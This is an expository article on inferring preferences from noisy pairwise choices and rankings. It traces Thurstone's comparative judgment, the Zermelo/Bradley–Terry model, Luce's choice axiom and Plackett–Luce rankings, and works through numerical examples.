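# Inferring preferences from noisy and inconsistent choices with pairwise comparisons and rankings

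## Choices, preferences and errors

Preference inference uses a person's choices to estimate how that person ranks the options. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which someone picks one of two options, or rankings, in which someone puts several options in order. Psychologists began to analyze such data statistically in the 1920s. Economists, market researchers and computer scientists later adopted the methods, which are now used for tasks ranging from recommending products to training language models. In all of these fields, preferences are difficult to infer because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

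Suppose a researcher asks Mara the same three questions every morning for 100 days: tea or coffee, coffee or juice, tea or juice? A dice roll then decides which of her three picks she gets to drink. She chooses tea over coffee 70 times, coffee over juice 70 times and tea over juice 70 times. She seems to rank tea first, coffee second and juice last. But she went against that ranking 30 times on each question, and the ranking alone does not explain those choices.

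The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. "Mara prefers tea to coffee" is therefore a statement about Mara and leaves open whether tea is the better drink. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) give two conditions for a strict preference to be consistent. First, Mara cannot prefer tea to coffee and also coffee to tea. Second, if she does not prefer tea to juice and does not prefer juice to coffee, she cannot prefer tea to coffee. Together, these conditions imply transitivity, so if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, she must prefer tea to juice.

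A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options Mara prefers. Any consistent preference over a finite set of options can be represented by many different sets of numbers. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her apparent ranking, and so do 50, 2 and 1, because a ranking doesn't show how much better tea is than the other options.

Choice frequencies may contain information about how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Mara's choice probability for tea over coffee is the share of times she would choose tea if she were asked the same question endlessly, and her 70 in 100 is an estimate of it. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reports that in a wide variety of tasks people choose more consistently the more strongly they prefer one option. The most common models of variable choice build on that regularity and treat a more lopsided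 split as a sign of a larger utility difference. Analysts often convert a choice probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For 0.7 that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85; for 0.3 it is about −0.85, for 0.9 about 2.20, and for an even split zero. Log-odds are easy to add and subtract because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper or lower limit. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, sets the log-odds for a pair equal to the difference between two scores.

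When a person's answers vary, transitivity has to be restated in terms of probabilities. The usual minimum is weak stochastic transitivity: if Mara takes tea over coffee at least half the time, and coffee over juice at least half the time, she takes tea over juice at least half the time. Her figures meet this condition. The version without probabilities also has critics. One of their examples uses 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one a grain sweeter. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent at every step but may still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Using probabilities partly answers this objection, because a choice frequency can change very slightly at each step and a great deal over a thousand. Researchers have disputed since 1969 whether people also hold circular strict preferences.

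### Why the answers vary

Mara may give the wrong answer because she says coffee when she means tea, or because she has stopped listening. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes two kinds of error. General lapses, which some researchers call "tremble noise", can affect any answer. Errors in the private estimates a person makes of each option before comparing them mostly affect choices between options she values about equally. Either kind can make Mara's answer wrong without changing her preference.

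A person's taste may also change between choices. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people made 210 choices each between pairs of snacks. The participants had first stated what they would pay for every snack, but they chose the one they had priced higher only 64 percent of the time. Sixty of the pairs appeared twice, and people repeated their choice more often when the second showing followed soon after the first. The gap between showings should not matter if the inconsistencies were only slips, so part of what looks like noise is drift in taste, even within one session.

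Whether a different choice counts as a change of taste depends on how one describes the options. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, discusses someone who drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because they need steady nerves for an important meeting. Their preference has reversed if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but not if one of the options is "tea before an important meeting".

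A systematic bias, unlike a slip, pushes choices in a particular direction. For example, Mara may favour whichever drink the researcher names first. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* lists mental shortcuts, misunderstanding of the problem and limited cognitive capacity among the explanations for choices that shift with the way a question is framed. Repeating a question word for word may not expose a bias, because the bias produces the same wrong answer both times. Participants in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* played identical games twice, on the reasoning that a hidden but regular influence produces matching choices and only random noise produces mismatches. Their choices did not always match, so regular influences alone could not explain them.

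Lastly, "Mara" may be several people, because experimenters seldom have enough answers from one person and so pool answers from many. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that a 60 percent share for one option fits both a population in which everyone picks it with probability 0.6 and one in which 60 percent of people always pick it and the rest never do. Si's main example is a snack experiment in which KitKat beat M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's beat fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat beat fruit snacks only 61 percent of the time. This would be odd for one chooser with a single utility scale, since KitKat should be further above fruit snacks than above M&M's and so should beat fruit snacks more often than it beats M&M's. Yet people who always choose the same way can produce exactly these figures if 58 percent of them rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit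 snacks third, another 39 percent put fruit snacks first, and 3 percent put fruit snacks between the two chocolates.

A group's choice frequencies can stay much the same while individuals switch their choices, so stable frequencies are not evidence that individuals choose consistently. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reports this pattern in choices between lotteries across two sessions.

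### The same figures from different choosers

Mara's own figures fit all four accounts. Suppose the researcher always names tea before coffee and coffee before juice.

| How the answers arise | Tea over coffee | Coffee over juice | Tea over juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips: Mara always prefers tea, then coffee, then juice, and gives the wrong answer 30% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Changing tastes: her order is tea, coffee, juice on 70% of mornings and the reverse on the others, and she never slips | 70% | 70% | 70% |
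| Bias: she always prefers juice, then coffee, then tea, but 70% of the time takes the first-named drink without thinking | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pooling: "Mara" is 100 customers, of whom 70 always rank tea, coffee, juice and 30 always rank the reverse | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The bias account is the awkward one, because there Mara's preference is the opposite of what the count suggests.

Other evidence can distinguish the accounts. If Mara slips independently on each question, her three answers on a given morning will form a circle (tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, or the reverse) with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent. If her tastes change only overnight and she never slips, her answers on a single morning will never form a circle. The researcher can test for the bias by naming the drinks in the opposite order. If the bias explains her choices,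 she would now choose juice over tea every time, whereas if she only slips, she would still choose tea on 70 percent of mornings. The researcher can detect pooling by recording who gave each answer.

Without such records, pooling can create a pattern that no one in the group shows. In another of Si's examples, adapted here to drinks, a third of customers rank the drinks tea, coffee, juice; a third rank them coffee, juice, tea; and a third rank them juice, tea, coffee. Two thirds then take tea over coffee, two thirds coffee over juice, and two thirds juice over tea. But pooling cannot explain every inconsistent pattern. If 90 percent take A over B and 90 percent take B over C, at least 80 percent do both. If everyone's preferences are fixed and consistent, those people also take A over C, so the group cannot split 60 to 40 between A and C.

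### What more data can and cannot do

Econometricians call a quantity identifiable if, under a model's assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, stresses that the question of identifiability comes before any estimation and that answering it always requires a model. The frequencies in the table do not make Mara's ranking identifiable, because slips and bias imply opposite rankings but would produce the same frequencies however many choices we observed. Her ranking becomes identifiable if we add an assumption that the data cannot supply, that she only slips and does so less than half the time. Under that assumption, she prefers whichever drink she takes more often.

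Observing more mornings reduces sampling error, the chance variation in how the mornings turned out. After 100 days the standard error on her 70 percent is about 4.6 percentage points, and after 10,000 days it is under half a point. More data does not correct a misspecified model, which is one that cannot match the process that produced the data under any setting of its parameters.

Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, consider someone choosing between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The utility of a sum x is x raised to the power α, so the person is risk-averse when α is below 1 and risk-seeking when it is above 1. If α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.9, the person prefers the sure $5 on 60 percent of occasions. Suppose the person also makes errors, with the log-odds of choosing the gamble equal to its expected utility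 minus the utility of the sure $5. When α is 0.4, the sure $5 has the higher utility by only 0.65, and the person still gambles about a third of the time. When α is 1.4, the gamble has the higher utility by 3.0, and the person chooses it 95 percent of the time. Averaged over all values of α, the person chooses the gamble 53 percent of the time. An analyst who assumed a fixed α plus errors would conclude that this person is risk-seeking, and observing more choices would only make the analyst more confident.

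Real data often leave it unclear whether inconsistent choices come from changing preferences or from errors. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, reanalysed an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues in which 30 people each saw ten pairs of lotteries 20 times and chose one lottery from the pair each time. They compared a model in which preferences change and answers contain no errors with one in which preferences stay fixed and answers contain errors. The changing-preference model fitted best for six people and the fixed-preference model for eight. Models that allow circular preferences fitted better for another seven, and there was too little evidence to classify the remaining nine.

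Stronger assumptions can make a test of stable preferences more conclusive. Since 1971 psychologists have reported that people look more cautious when they choose between two lotteries than when they put a value on each, and many took this as a sign that stable preferences do not exist. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that noise alone can produce such a gap. Someone who prefers the safer lottery might pick it 95 percent of the time but value it higher only 60 percent of the time, because valuing is the noisier task. Across 323 earlier experiments, they could statistically rule out stable preferences only 20 percent of the time, even under their strictest assumptions. They then used data in which the same people had both chosen and valued, added the assumption that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, and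 rejected stability in roughly 80 percent of 84 groupings. The departures from stability had no overall direction. As they acknowledge, such a rejection may mean that preferences are unstable or that the assumptions about noise and tastes are false.

### Ranking objects and ranking labels

One can describe each drink by features such as caffeine, sugar and temperature, and learn how Mara weighs them. Machine-learning researchers call this object ranking, and it can also predict how she would rank a drink she didn't encounter in the study, such as cocoa. Alternatively, one can treat tea, coffee and juice as just names and describe the chooser or the occasion by features such as her age, the hour and the meal. This is label ranking, which can be extended to new people. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of predicting from age, education and occupation how a traveller ranks car, train,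 bus and bicycle. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences*, add a mixed case with features on both sides, such as the pages and queries in web search.

When ranking objects, one utility function over features can cover every drink, but when ranking labels, each name needs its own utility, which may vary with the chooser. In both cases, as Kliegr and colleagues note, scoring options one at a time forces the predicted ranking to be transitive. Methods that learn directly which of two options wins don't impose this constraint.

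### Two readings of "underlying preference"

An underlying preference is the ordering of options that a method assumes lies behind a person's variable choices. Philosophers and economists disagree about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish the view that preferences are real phenomena, on a par with electrons, from the view that they are constructs that re-describe what people do. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states.

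Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, raises two objections to that proposal. The first is that choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, has not shown a liking for wasabi. The second is that if preferring tea is nothing more than choosing tea, the preference cannot explain the choice. Thoma still defends the behavioural reading. A consistent ranking needs finely described options, such as tea on a morning with a meeting and enough milk in the house, and she doubts that people have mental attitudes that detailed. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, replies to her and other critics and maintains that preferences are mental evaluations that take everything relevant into account.

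If Mara chooses tea because it is usually named first, the mental and behavioural readings disagree about her preferences. On the mental reading, she prefers juice, and a fitted model that ranks tea first is wrong about her, however well it predicts her morning choices. On the behavioural reading, the same model is a fair summary as long as the researcher keeps to the usual order. Once the order changes, a behaviourist has to describe the options more finely, as "tea, named first" and "tea, named second", and rank those.

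## Scores from paired choices, 1927–1952

Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who founded the statistical study of paired choices, took no position on whether preferences exist in the mind. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) assumes only that a person has some inner response to each thing they judge, and readers could think of this response as mental, neural or chemical. Thurstone taught at the University of Chicago, where he was expected to have students judge which of two weights felt heavier. He later recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he found it more interesting to ask which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offenses was more serious. He tabulated the proportion of students who made each choice and looked for a theory that would fit the whole table. Such a theory should let him calculate a few missing proportions from the rest.

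### Thurstone's law

Thurstone called the inner response a discriminal process. It varies from one occasion to the next, so a teacher may find the same handwriting specimen rather good on Monday and mediocre on Tuesday. The specimen's scale value, S, is the response it most often produces. Its discriminal dispersion, σ, is the standard deviation of the responses, which is larger for ambiguous specimens. When the teacher compares two specimens, she picks the one that produces the higher response at that moment, so she sometimes picks the one with the lower scale value. Economists later called any model of this form a "random utility model".

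If the responses follow normal distributions, so does the difference between them. The mean of the difference is S₁ − S₂, and its standard deviation depends on the two dispersions and on r, the correlation between the two responses. Specimen 1 wins whenever the difference is positive, so its share of wins shows how many standard deviations lie between the mean and zero. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the law:

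S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the normal deviate for specimen 1's share of wins, which is 0 when the share is 50 percent, 1 when it is about 84 percent and −1 when it is about 16 percent. The correlation r is positive if a teacher in a generous mood rates both specimens higher, and negative if a very good specimen makes the one beside it look worse.

Each pair of specimens supplies one equation. If r could differ from pair to pair, there would always be more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone assumed a single r for the whole series. With n specimens, that leaves 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 equations, so at least five specimens are needed. Case V, the most drastic of his further simplifications, assumes that the responses are uncorrelated and that every specimen has the same dispersion. If that dispersion is the unit of measurement, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = √2 x₁₂.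 Thurstone considered Case V suitable for coarse scaling, warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test, and expected a less drastic version to prove the most useful. Case V nevertheless became the most popular version, as Tsukida and Gupta (2011) note in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*.

### The seriousness of crimes

For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, Thurstone gave 266 Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offenses, ranging from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offense in each pair and guessed if they had to. For example, 75.4 percent of those who compared forgery with bootlegging underlined forgery. Thurstone converted every proportion to a normal deviate, summed the deviates for each offense, and put vagrancy, the least serious, at zero. All four sex offenses scored higher than every property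 offense.

Thurstone then estimated a separate dispersion for each offense and used the scores and dispersions to recalculate the proportions. Seduction had a score of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The gap of 0.711 is 0.94 times the standard deviation of the difference, √(0.438² + 0.613²), which implies that 83 percent of students should think seduction worse. The actual figure was 82 percent. For other pairs, the calculated percentages were off by as much as 9 points. Because the scores came from the same proportions, this tested whether one scale could summarize the table, but not how well the scale would predict new judgments.

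When students compared homicide with rape, 56 percent called homicide worse, but rape scored higher on the scale because of how students judged each against the other 17 offenses. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be due to chance, and 56 percent of 266 students is only about two standard errors from an even split.

Thurstone admitted that he had developed the theory for one person judging the same pair hundreds of times, whereas each student judged each pair once. His dispersions therefore reflect both disagreement among students and each student's own wavering, which is the pooling problem again. He later conceded that a normal distribution is implausible for a group's tastes in foods such as oysters and artichokes.

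### Zermelo's chess players

Chess organizers ranked players by counting wins, which works well if every player meets every other equally often. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (1929; English translation 2001), observed that this fails completely when a tournament breaks off early and some players have played more games than others. He gave each player i a positive number πᵢ, the playing strength, and proposed that

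P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A player of strength 4 should thus win four of every six games against a player of strength 2. This is the Bradley–Terry model under an earlier name. A player's score is the natural logarithm of their strength.

Zermelo looked for the strengths that would make the actual results most probable, a method now called maximum likelihood. If i beat j wᵢⱼ times and the games are independent, the probability of the whole record is

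L = ∏ [πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]^wᵢⱼ

with one factor for each ordered pair of players. To find the maximum, take the logarithm of L, differentiate with respect to each strength and set the result to zero. At the maximum, every player's expected number of wins equals the number they really won:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Here Wᵢ is player i's total wins and nᵢⱼ is the number of games between i and j. No formula solves these equations directly in general, but rearranging them gives a rule for improving a guess:

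new πᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

One starts with any positive strengths and repeats the update until they stop changing. Zermelo's procedure is reliable but slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, grouped the terms differently and obtained an equally simple update that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster:

new πᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

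*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) showed that the speed depends on revising the strengths one at a time and using each new value immediately. Newman's version may never converge if it revises them all at once.

Statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s, according to David and Edwards (2001) in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, found one earlier citation, from 1955. By then others had rediscovered the model. The rating system that the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s has the same basis.

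### Bradley, Terry and the tasting panels

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's formula independently in 1952. Bradley was interested in taste tests, where no instrument measures what matters and a taster's palate tires after a few samples. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) described the formula as a heuristic extension of the ordinary binomial model for two options. The model is attractive because it describes choices among ten options with nine free parameters, instead of a separate probability for each of the 45 pairs. The Plackett–Luce model later extended it to rankings.

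Bradley's main example is a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters compared some pairs far more often than others and never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other.

| Version | Comparisons | Wins | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 0.143 |

Version 1 has the second-most wins but the lowest strength. It took part in more than twice as many comparisons as versions 3 and 4, and it lost to both more often than it won. The fitted strengths imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62 percent of the time, although no taster compared them.

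That figure depends on the model being right, so Bradley compared the model's fit with that of one that gives every pair its own probability. The chi-square statistic was 2.02 on 2 degrees of freedom, about what chance would produce. He reported that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data. When it did not, one option often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

The 1952 paper also contains a warning about pooling judges' choices. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. Bradley's tests show that the judges disagreed about the diets, but the pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 make the diets look nearly equal.

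### Who must have beaten whom

The likelihood has a finite maximum only if, however one splits the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) quotes it. When the condition holds, the solution is also unique, apart from the choice of scale.

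An option that wins every comparison breaks the condition. Raising its strength makes the record more probable, so no finite strength fits best. But the condition can fail even if every option has both won and lost. Bradley imagines that tasters had always preferred versions 2 and 3 to versions 1 and 4. The results within each group would still fix the odds at 46 to 17 for version 2 over version 3 and 23 to 34 for version 1 over version 4, but the strengths of versions 2 and 3 relative to the other two would grow without limit.

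Thurstone's original procedure fails sooner, because the normal deviate of a unanimous vote is infinite. One common remedy is to count zero wins as half a win. Tsukida and Gupta prefer to fit Thurstone's model by maximum likelihood too, which can handle a unanimous pair if other results connect the options. Newman recommends assuming beforehand that each player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as giving every player an extra win and loss against an average opponent, and it keeps all the strengths finite.

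### One set of choices, fitted twice

Suppose someone compares options A, B and C, with 15 comparisons per pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times and A beats C 12 times. A has 22 wins in all, B has 15 and C has 8. Now put the strengths 4, 2 and 1 into Zermelo's update:

- A: 22 / (15/6 + 15/5) = 22 / 5.5 = 4
- B: 15 / (15/6 + 15/3) = 15 / 7.5 = 2
- C: 8 / (15/5 + 15/3) = 8 / 8 = 1

The update returns the same strengths. Every option has beaten every other at least three times, so Ford's condition holds and these strengths maximize the likelihood. Someone who didn't know the answer could start with equal strengths. The ratio would then be 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 after one round of updates, 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 after two, and 3.76 : 2.03 : 1 after three.

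The strengths also reproduce all three proportions exactly, which is unusual. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. Since A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1, or 12 times in 15. Mara's choices of drinks break this rule. She chose tea over coffee 70 percent of the time and coffee over juice 70 percent of the time, which would imply about 84 percent for tea over juice, but she chose tea only 70 percent of the time. The best-fitting scores give 64, 64 and 76 percent, because errors in the model are less frequent when options are further apart.

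Thurstone's Case V converts the proportions to normal deviates. Ten wins in 15 gives 0.431, and 12 in 15 gives 0.842. The deviates for A over B and B over C add up to 0.861, slightly more than the 0.842 for A over C, so no set of scores fits perfectly. The least-squares solution gives each option the average of its deviates against all three options, counting zero for itself. A's score is (0.431 + 0.842)/3 = 0.424, B's is 0 and C's is −0.424. The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two responses.

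| Pair | Actual wins in 15 | Bradley–Terry gap | Expected wins | Thurstone gap | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 0.693 | 10.00 | 0.424 | 9.96 |
| B over C | 10 | 0.693 | 10.00 | 0.424 | 9.96 |
| A over C | 12 | 1.386 | 12.00 | 0.848 | 12.03 |

The two models are hard to tell apart on larger data sets as well. If A beats B and B beats C two thirds of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 80.0 percent of the time and Case V implies 80.5 percent. That difference would reach two standard errors only after roughly 20,000 comparisons of A with C. Hamilton and colleagues report that fits of the two models are usually very similar in practice.

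Sampling error matters far more here than the choice of model. With 15 comparisons per pair, the standard error of the Bradley–Terry gap between A and B is about 0.46, so a gap of 0.693 is weak evidence that A's true score is higher than B's.

### What the scores measure

Strengths of 400, 200 and 100 fit the example as well as 4, 2 and 1, because multiplying every strength by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. On the logarithmic scale, adding the same constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the person likes or dislikes all three options.

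Analysts have to add a convention to report a single set of numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two common ones: making the scores sum to zero and setting one option's score to zero. The first turns the strengths in the example into 2, 1 and 0.5, and each strength is then the odds of beating an option with an average score. Zermelo made the strengths in his own example sum to 100, which would give about 57, 29 and 14 here. A's strength is twice B's under every convention, but this only means that A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and A need not be twice as good. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to compare options using logarithms.

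The size of a score difference depends on the noise that the model assumes. The same 10 wins in 15 produced a gap of 0.693 in the Bradley–Terry model and 0.424 in the Thurstone fit above. In Thurstone's own unit, the discriminal dispersion, the second gap is 0.600. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.81, whereas the Thurstone fit sets it to 1. Dividing each gap by its model's standard deviation gives 0.38 and 0.42, which are much closer. The choices measure the utility difference relative to the noise, so doubling both would leave every choice probability unchanged.

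Comparing scores between people is risky. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by the same amount for Ann and for Bill, but Bill's responses vary twice as much. If Ann picks A 84 percent of the time, Bill will pick it 69 percent of the time, and the fitted gap between his scores will be half of hers. An analyst could not tell from these choices alone whether Bill cares less about the difference or is less consistent.

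The same problem can arise within one scale. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagined three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before. Suppose their dispersions are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The second specimen lies 1 unit above the first, and the third lies 1.5 units above the second. Judges would prefer the better specimen in each pair 71 percent of the time, and an analyst using Case V would wrongly conclude that the two gaps are equal.

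The assumed shape of the noise also affects the scores, mainly for lopsided pairs. In his study of crimes, Thurstone argued that if 90 percent of people think A worse than B and 55 percent think B worse than C, the gap between A and B must be much larger than the gap between B and C. It is about 10 times as large under Case V and 11 times under Bradley–Terry. If the first figure were 99 percent, the ratios would be about 19 and 23.

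For a single judge, Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale, but he thought experiments could test it. He expected flat distributions, in which every response within a range is equally likely, to produce gross discrepancies between theory and data. Three options with moderate win rates would not reveal such discrepancies. If A beats B two thirds of the time, and B beats C equally often, flat distributions imply that A beats C in about 1,200 of 1,500 comparisons, while normal curves imply about 1,208.

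## Probability models for larger choice sets and rankings, from 1957

The Bradley–Terry model covers choices between two options, but people also choose from larger sets and rank whole lists. The statistician Colin Mallows published a model of rankings in 1957, and the psychologist Duncan Luce published a theory of choice from sets of any size in 1959. Luce's theory includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case, so it is the easier one to start with.

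### Luce's choice axiom

Suppose Mara's menu lists tea, coffee and juice. Luce's axiom requires her chance of choosing tea to equal her chance of choosing either hot drink, multiplied by her chance of choosing tea when the menu lists only the hot drinks. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, write this for any menu M and any smaller menu M′ inside it that contains a:

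P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × Σ P(b, M)

The sum runs over every option b in M′. If every option has some chance of winning, a formula for all choices follows in one step. Let v(a) be the probability of choosing a from the complete set of options. Using the complete set as M and dividing by the sum gives

P(a, M′) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

Each option therefore has one positive number, its strength, and the probability of choosing it from any menu is its strength divided by the total strength of the options on that menu. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the earlier example, the person's strengths for A, B and C were 4, 2 and 1, so they should choose A from all three options 4/7 of the time.

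If u(a) is the natural logarithm of v(a), the formula becomes e^u(a) / Σ e^u(b). Computer scientists call this softmax or Boltzmann choice, and economists call it the multinomial logit model. Analysts often divide the utilities, u(a), by a scale before exponentiating. A larger scale makes the choice probabilities more even, and a smaller one concentrates them on the option with the highest utility.

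Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options are the same on every menu. If C is removed, A's share rises from 4/7 to 4/6 and B's rises from 2/7 to 2/6, so the odds stay at 2 to 1. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. It is convenient because it lets an analyst predict choices from a menu that nobody has seen yet.

The axiom can also be tested when a researcher has offered only a few menus. For example, if people choose from {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}, and a beats d more often than b does, Luce's rule implies that they choose a more often than b from the menu of three. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm proved more generally that the data fit Luce's rule if and only if the odds multiply to 1 along every chain of overlapping menus that returns to its starting option. Options that no chain connects can't be placed on a common scale. If someone has chosen only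 between a and b, and separately among c, d and e, their choices give no evidence about whether a is better than c.

### The noise that produces softmax

Luce's axiom is only about choices, whereas Thurstone began with varying inner responses, but the two approaches can lead to the same model. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Eric Holman and Anthony Marley with showing that Thurstone's Case V becomes Luce's model if one replaces the normal distribution with another bell-shaped one, now usually called the Gumbel distribution. It has a longer tail on the right, and the probability that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e^−x).

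To see why it works, write S for Σ e^u(b). Option a wins with a response near x if its own response lands there and all the others fall below. Multiplying those chances gives a density of

e^u(a) × e^−x × exp(−S e^−x)

The total over all values of x is e^(u(a)) / S, which is the softmax formula. Yellott proved that, among models with independent disturbances of the same shape, only the Gumbel distribution gives Luce's rule for both pairs and triples. Other distributions can also give the rule for pairs alone.

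Yellott also gave a reason to prefer the Gumbel distribution. If someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, the chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same when there are a hundred identical servings of each. Only Gumbel disturbances guarantee that. With normal disturbances, the highest of a hundred responses varies less than a single response, so the most-liked drink would be chosen more often from the larger menu.

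### Near-duplicate options

Luce's rule gives much less plausible answers if only one option is duplicated. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using a Debussy quartet and one Beethoven symphony under two conductors. Transport researchers usually illustrate it with buses. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the bus. If half the buses are red and half blue, and the colours are treated as separate options, then car, red bus and blue bus all have the same strength. Each gets a third of the trips, so driving falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. But the colour of the buses should not affect how often people drive, so one would expect 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus.

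Betancourt's *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) gives the general formula. If the odds of driving over taking the blue bus are r to 1, adding an identical red bus reduces the car's share from r/(r + 1) to r/(r + 2), so someone who drove 75 percent of the time would now drive 60 percent. Removing an option causes the opposite error. If the actual shares are 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus, and the red bus stops running, Luce's rule predicts that some red bus riders will switch to driving, raising the car's share to 67 percent. Betancourt notes that a shift from cars to buses would make sense if the extra bus shortened the wait.

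The problem comes from assuming that the disturbances are independent. A commuter who feels like taking the bus will feel that way about both colours, so the two buses should have correlated disturbances. Thurstone's law already allowed for this with its correlation r. Suppose all three options have equal average utility and normal disturbances, and only the buses are correlated. The car's share rises from 33 percent at a correlation of 0 to 38 percent at 0.5, 45 percent at 0.9 and 50 percent at 1.

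The nested logit model has a similar effect and keeps a simple formula. An analyst puts the buses in a group, or nest, and gives the group a joint strength of (Σ v^(1/λ))^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the model is the same as Luce's rule, and as λ approaches 0 two equal buses count as one. At λ = 1/2, two buses of strength 1 have a joint strength of about 1.41, and a car of strength 1 gets about 41 percent of the trips.

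Analysts who want to estimate such correlations need data from varied menus because, as Betancourt points out, choices from a single menu cannot show how people substitute one option for another. Pooling people's choices complicates estimation further, since a group can break Luce's rule even when every member obeys it. Suppose half of all commuters favour the car over the bus by 9 to 1, the other half favour the bus by 9 to 1, and everyone obeys Luce's rule. Adding a red bus reduces the car's overall share from 50 to only 44 percent.

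### Rankings as repeated choices

Luce's rule extends naturally to rankings. Let someone choose the best option from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on, with the same strengths throughout. This is the Plackett–Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, who wrote about it in 1975. For strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking A first, B second and C third is

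4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 8/21

The same model results from giving each option a single Gumbel response and sorting the options by response. This explains why A comes above C in 4/5 of the rankings, as in a direct comparison, however many other options are on the list. If a person names only their top three, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of just those three choices.

If the person instead built the ranking from the bottom, choosing the worst remaining option each time with probability proportional to 1/v, the pairwise choice probabilities would be the same, but C would come last in 57 percent of rankings rather than 61 percent. Pairwise data therefore cannot show which ranking model is right.

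### Rankings as scattered copies

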